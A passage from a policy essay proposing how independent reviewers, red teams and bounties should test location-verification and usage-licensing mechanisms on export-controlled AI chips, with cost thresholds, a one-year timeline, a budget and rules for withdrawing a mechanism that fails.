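Reviewers may find it harder to get into the factory than to get the code. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them, and the June text does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to firms that only fabricate chips. If a contractor loads the device keys, reviewers may need Nvidia to arrange for them to watch. The agreement that gives reviewers documents and protects them from lawsuits should also require Nvidia to get them into the plant.

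The Megaspeed case shows why reviewers should test people as well as chips. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. It had no customers and almost no money. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Laboratory tests on the chips would not have revealed either problem.

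Investigators can test such decisions by posing as buyers. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used a front company to buy sensitive military and dual-use items from American suppliers. It then posted dummy versions of some of them abroad, and no one stopped it. A similar test for AI chips would show whether sellers check who their customers are and whether anyone notices when a chip goes missing.

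### Who could carry it out

Every organisation with the necessary skills also has some reason to prefer one result.

| Institution | What it offers | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Laboratories, and experience from its 1988 test of a copying control | Belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does; defended Clipper and standardised Dual_EC |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI centre | Specialists in testing AI models | Also belongs to Commerce; relies on AI companies' voluntary cooperation |
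| National laboratories | Equipment for physical attacks, and long experience of defeating seals | Several work for the Energy Department, which Commerce must consult on the rule, and run supercomputers with Nvidia chips |
| NSA | Found problems in every wiretapping switch submitted to it | May want to keep a flaw for its own spying |
| Universities and private laboratories | Found many of the flaws in earlier mechanisms | May depend on chipmakers for grants or contracts |
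| Agencies in allied countries | Credibility with foreign buyers | May want to protect their own chip trade, or keep flaws for their own spies |

Commerce should not choose the reviewers alone, because they would be reviewing its own rule. The government also earns money from some chip exports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes how H200 chips bound for China pass through a US testing laboratory so that a 25% tariff applies. A finding that led Congress to restrict exports further could reduce that income.

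Supporters of location checks have interests too. GeoComply, which sells location technology, co-wrote a paper backing the bill, so it would be a poor reviewer. The academics who wrote with O'Gara and colleagues include hardware-security specialists at universities in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. They have the right skills, but some may have to judge mechanisms they helped develop.

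The GAO could choose the reviewers and hold their contracts. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. However, the GAO works for Congress, so lawmakers who support the bill could put pressure on it. It could have a national laboratory attack the key store, university or commercial teams examine the code, and an allied agency publish its own opinion of the result. The conflicts of interest would remain, but no single organisation could easily hide a bad finding.

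### Attacking the prototype and answering the findings

A red team should start before the bounty opens, because its members can read confidential documents and the maker can fix what they find before a crowd starts looking. Two small teams may also be better than one large one, since the overlap between their results helps in estimating how much they missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

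Suppose Team A finds eight serious flaws and Team B finds six, with four flaws on both lists. Team B found half of the flaws that Team A found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Since Team B found six, the total is about 12. Together the teams found 10, so about two remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones. But it gives Commerce some idea of how far to trust a favourable report.

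The maker would have to respond to each finding in writing by committing to repair the flaw by a certain date, disputing the finding with evidence, or accepting the risk and explaining why. The Commerce Department would then add its own view. Under this rule, NIST would have had to disclose, before Clipper became a standard, that users could bypass the escrow and that officials had accepted that risk.

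Congress would probably need to write the duty to answer objections into the law. A US agency that ignores serious objections to a rule normally risks losing in court. But the June text applies a section of the 2018 export-control law that exempts decisions from the usual rule-making procedures and from most court challenges.

The published report should give the cost of each successful attack and list what the reviewers did not test. Details of unrepaired flaws should go in a confidential annex. The June text sets no release date for its classified annex. A better rule would release the annex automatically, perhaps after six months for a firmware flaw, unless the reviewers agreed to an extension.

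### What counts as a pass

Since the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings, a ping doesn't have to be unbeatable. It should pass if it meets three conditions after repairs:

- The cheapest known way around it costs a large ring more per chip than the ring would gain.
- No known flaw lets an intruder control a lawful owner's chip or read its data.
- False alarms are rare enough for officials to investigate them.

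The cost condition can be stated as a number. Suppose a ring moves 8,000 chips, like the one that supplied Russia, and, as before, spends $5 million finding a method, gains $10,000 a chip and has a 5% chance of losing each one. The search costs $625 a chip. At $37,500 a chip, the price in the Russian deal, the expected loss is $1,875 a chip. The ring is deterred only if using the method costs at least another $7,500 a chip. If someone published the method, the ring would have no search cost, and that figure would rise only to $8,125.

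Smugglers may know a cheaper method than the reviewers found, so Commerce might double the higher figure and require about $16,000. The figures for the gain and the chance of loss are invented, and Commerce would have to replace them with estimates from its own investigations. It should make those estimates before the review starts, because afterwards it could choose figures that give the answer it wants.

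The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how many cases staff can investigate. Suppose the ten employees the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need could together investigate 20 cases a week. If the scheme covered 100,000 chips, the check could wrongly flag at most 20 of them each week, or one in 5,000.

A government may also want to use a successful review as a reason to relax export controls, and the June text asks Commerce for recommendations on this. O'Gara and colleagues think confidence in a mechanism might have to be "extremely high" for that. If a ping fails, officials are roughly where they started if it was only an extra safeguard, but worse off if they allowed more exports because of it. The review report should therefore state which use the mechanism has been approved for.

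Someone must also have the power to block a requirement. A ping requirement could start on its fixed date unless the reviewers certify that the ping fails the cost condition or endangers lawful owners. Commerce could overrule them only by giving Congress 30 days' notice with supporting figures, as the June text requires for a waiver. Commerce could decide alone whether the false-alarm rate was acceptable, since its own staff would bear the burden of false alarms. A maker would have no veto. If it withheld chips or documents, Commerce would refuse to accept pings from its products, and its customers would need inspections instead, which CSET found less cost-effective.

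### Why usage licensing needs a stricter test

To pass review, a licensing system must raise smugglers' costs and almost never disable a lawful chip, because a faulty system can stop lawful owners' computers. A trial cannot easily show that failures are this rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one renewal in a million fails, testers would need about 3 million renewals without a failure. Under Foster's plan for six-month licences, 100,000 chips would renew 200,000 times a year, so the test would take 15 years.

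Even that calculation assumes failures happen one at a time. If an attacker or a software error shut down the issuing office, every renewal would fail together. Reviewers should assume this will happen at some point and measure the consequences. They could take over the issuing office in a trial, refuse all renewals, and see whether owners can restore service before any chip stops. A system should fail the review if one office, one stolen key or one official could stop lawful chips before their owners could restore service.

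Reviewers can measure how a licence's length affects both recovery time and the use of stolen chips, but Congress should decide how to balance the two because the choice is political.

The tests would also have to start earlier. If the licence check is built into the chip, reviewers need to examine the design and a reprogrammable prototype before the maker commits to production, then attack the first finished chips. A major chip redesign takes two to three years, so this process could not fit into a one-year deadline.

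The default for licensing should be the reverse of the default for pings. The requirement would not start until the reviewers certified that the system had passed, and Commerce could not overrule them. Makers could then delay the requirement by withholding chips, so Congress would need to set fines for doing so.

### A review of pings in one year

The June text leaves enough time to review a ping before it becomes compulsory, but not enough for every step. The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

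| Days after signing | Review | Deadline in the June text |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Commerce publishes the threat model and specification; reviewers receive code and chips | |
| 30–180 | Red team attacks the whole system | |
| 180–210 | Makers answer each finding | Day 210 (29 July 2027): report to Congress |
| 210–300 | Makers repair flaws; public bounty runs | Day 270 (27 September): draft rule |
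| 270–330 | Reviewers retest the repairs and check reports from the bounty | |
| 330–365 | Reviewers certify the result; Commerce decides | Day 365 (31 December): final rule and requirement |

Google's nine-month review of TDX would have taken 45 person-months if all five people named on the report worked full-time. Ten people working full-time could do 50 person-months in the five months available here. The table below adds specialists for the physical attacks that Google left out, and assumes $240,000 a year per person and $34,000 per chip.

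| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people on the protocol, firmware and servers for five months | Google's TDX review | $1,000,000 |
| Four people on extracting device keys for five months | Midnight Blue needed about four months to extract TETRA's ciphers | $400,000 |
| Two people on key loading and office procedures for five months | Assumed | $200,000 |
| Six people to retest repairs for two months | Assumed | $240,000 |
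| 50 chips, some to be destroyed | Price that Megaspeed appears to have paid | $1,700,000 |
| Laboratory time and equipment | Assumed | $1,000,000 |
| Bounty payments | Assumed; far above the 38,000 francs that Swiss Post paid in July 2026 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5,040,000** |

The total is about the price of 150 AI chips. Private specialists may charge twice the rate used in the table, which would raise the total to nearly $7 million. Congress would have to provide the money separately, because the Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate covers only new BIS staff.

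To keep to this calendar, the GAO would have to choose the reviewers before the president signed the bill, because government contracts can easily take months. It could start with a national laboratory that already works for the government. The prototype would also have to exist by then, and Nvidia may be able to supply one, given what Foster says the company told him privately.

The review would also have to cover less. Sixteen people could examine one maker's ping on one generation of chips, but probably not every product the bill covers. Inspections or company declarations would cover other chips until their own reviews. Ten people working for five months can do as much as five people working for nine, but they may have less time to develop a difficult attack. The search for ways to extract keys should therefore continue after day 180, with a second report before the final decision.

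Commerce would have to do part of the bill's research earlier, because the cost condition requires an estimate of circumvention costs by day 210, which Commerce could otherwise leave for two years. If the red team found that smugglers could extract keys cheaply, no repair would be ready by day 365, so Commerce would have to use inspections for that generation of chips.

The pilot would have to come after day 365. Since the June text lets requirements vary, Commerce could require pings from a few operators for six months and use inspections elsewhere. According to rebuilding.tech, BIS previously made one authorisation for foreign data centres depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and named timing checks as a possible method. The Trump administration abandoned the wider programme in May 2025, but BIS could again offer easier licences to attract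 volunteers for a pilot.

During the pilot, officials could secretly move a few chips, with their owners' consent, to see whether anyone notices. At least one site should be in a country that restricts data exports, because the June text requires the draft rule to explain how the checks would work in such countries.

### Ways to withdraw a mechanism

A favourable review can be wrong, so the law should specify in advance how officials will respond if the mechanism is later broken. If a few device keys are stolen, the maker can revoke them. Commerce could test this during the pilot by asking the maker, without warning, to revoke several hundred test keys. It would measure how long the servers kept accepting those keys and how many lawful chips they wrongly rejected. A central chip registry, which IAPS recommends for other reasons, would help officials find the affected owners.

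The requirement should expire after a fixed period unless a new review supports it. Three years would match the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. The US exemption that lets researchers bypass software protections already needs renewal every three years. Without an expiry date, a mechanism that smugglers had beaten could remain in use because a company found it useful, as HDCP did.

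A class break requires a faster response. The June text allows the final rule to require companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a chip's responses. Commerce should use that power, since smugglers will not report their own methods. If the reviewers confirmed that someone could defeat every chip of one generation for less than the pass figure, Commerce would have 30 days to stop accepting pings from those chips as proof of location. The chips would keep working, and exports would continue with inspections.

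This would work only if BIS kept enough inspectors. If it dismissed them because pings were cheaper, it would have no fallback when the pings failed.

Suspending usage licensing must also leave lawful chips running. The issuing office could prepare long-lasting emergency licences, but smugglers would want to steal them, so reviewers would have to attack the emergency procedure as well as the normal one.

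### Speed, capture and false assurance

A review need not lengthen deadlines that Rehman already considers too long, because it can run alongside the steps the bill requires. If makers need about a year to put a check in place, as Avellar expects, they would still be preparing while the reviewers worked. Inspections and declarations could start earlier.

Someone who expects the decisive period of AI development in 2027 may find even a year too long to wait, and could reasonably require pings within a few months and review them afterwards, because an update can correct most of the code. But an update can't make a leaked device key secret again, so reviewers should at least examine how the maker creates and stores keys before officials rely on them. The argument for requiring pings before reviewing them does not extend to licensing.

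Industry could still capture the review. Nvidia controls most of the evidence that reviewers need, and most specialists in its chips have worked with the company. Fixed dates, government pay and a rule barring reviewers from working for a chipmaker for two years afterwards would limit its influence. The reviewers could also publish a list of the documents a chipmaker refused to supply. A company might still hide a weakness by describing its design incompletely, so some of the team should study finished chips without relying on the maker's account.

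False assurance is harder to prevent, because officials and companies will want to describe a mechanism that passed as "secure". In the earlier example, a design that passed still had a 29% chance of containing a serious flaw. The certificate should therefore state the reviewers' result in terms that are hard to exaggerate, such as "16 people found no way to defeat this check for less than $16,000 a chip in five months". It should also include the estimate of how many flaws both teams missed and its expiry date.
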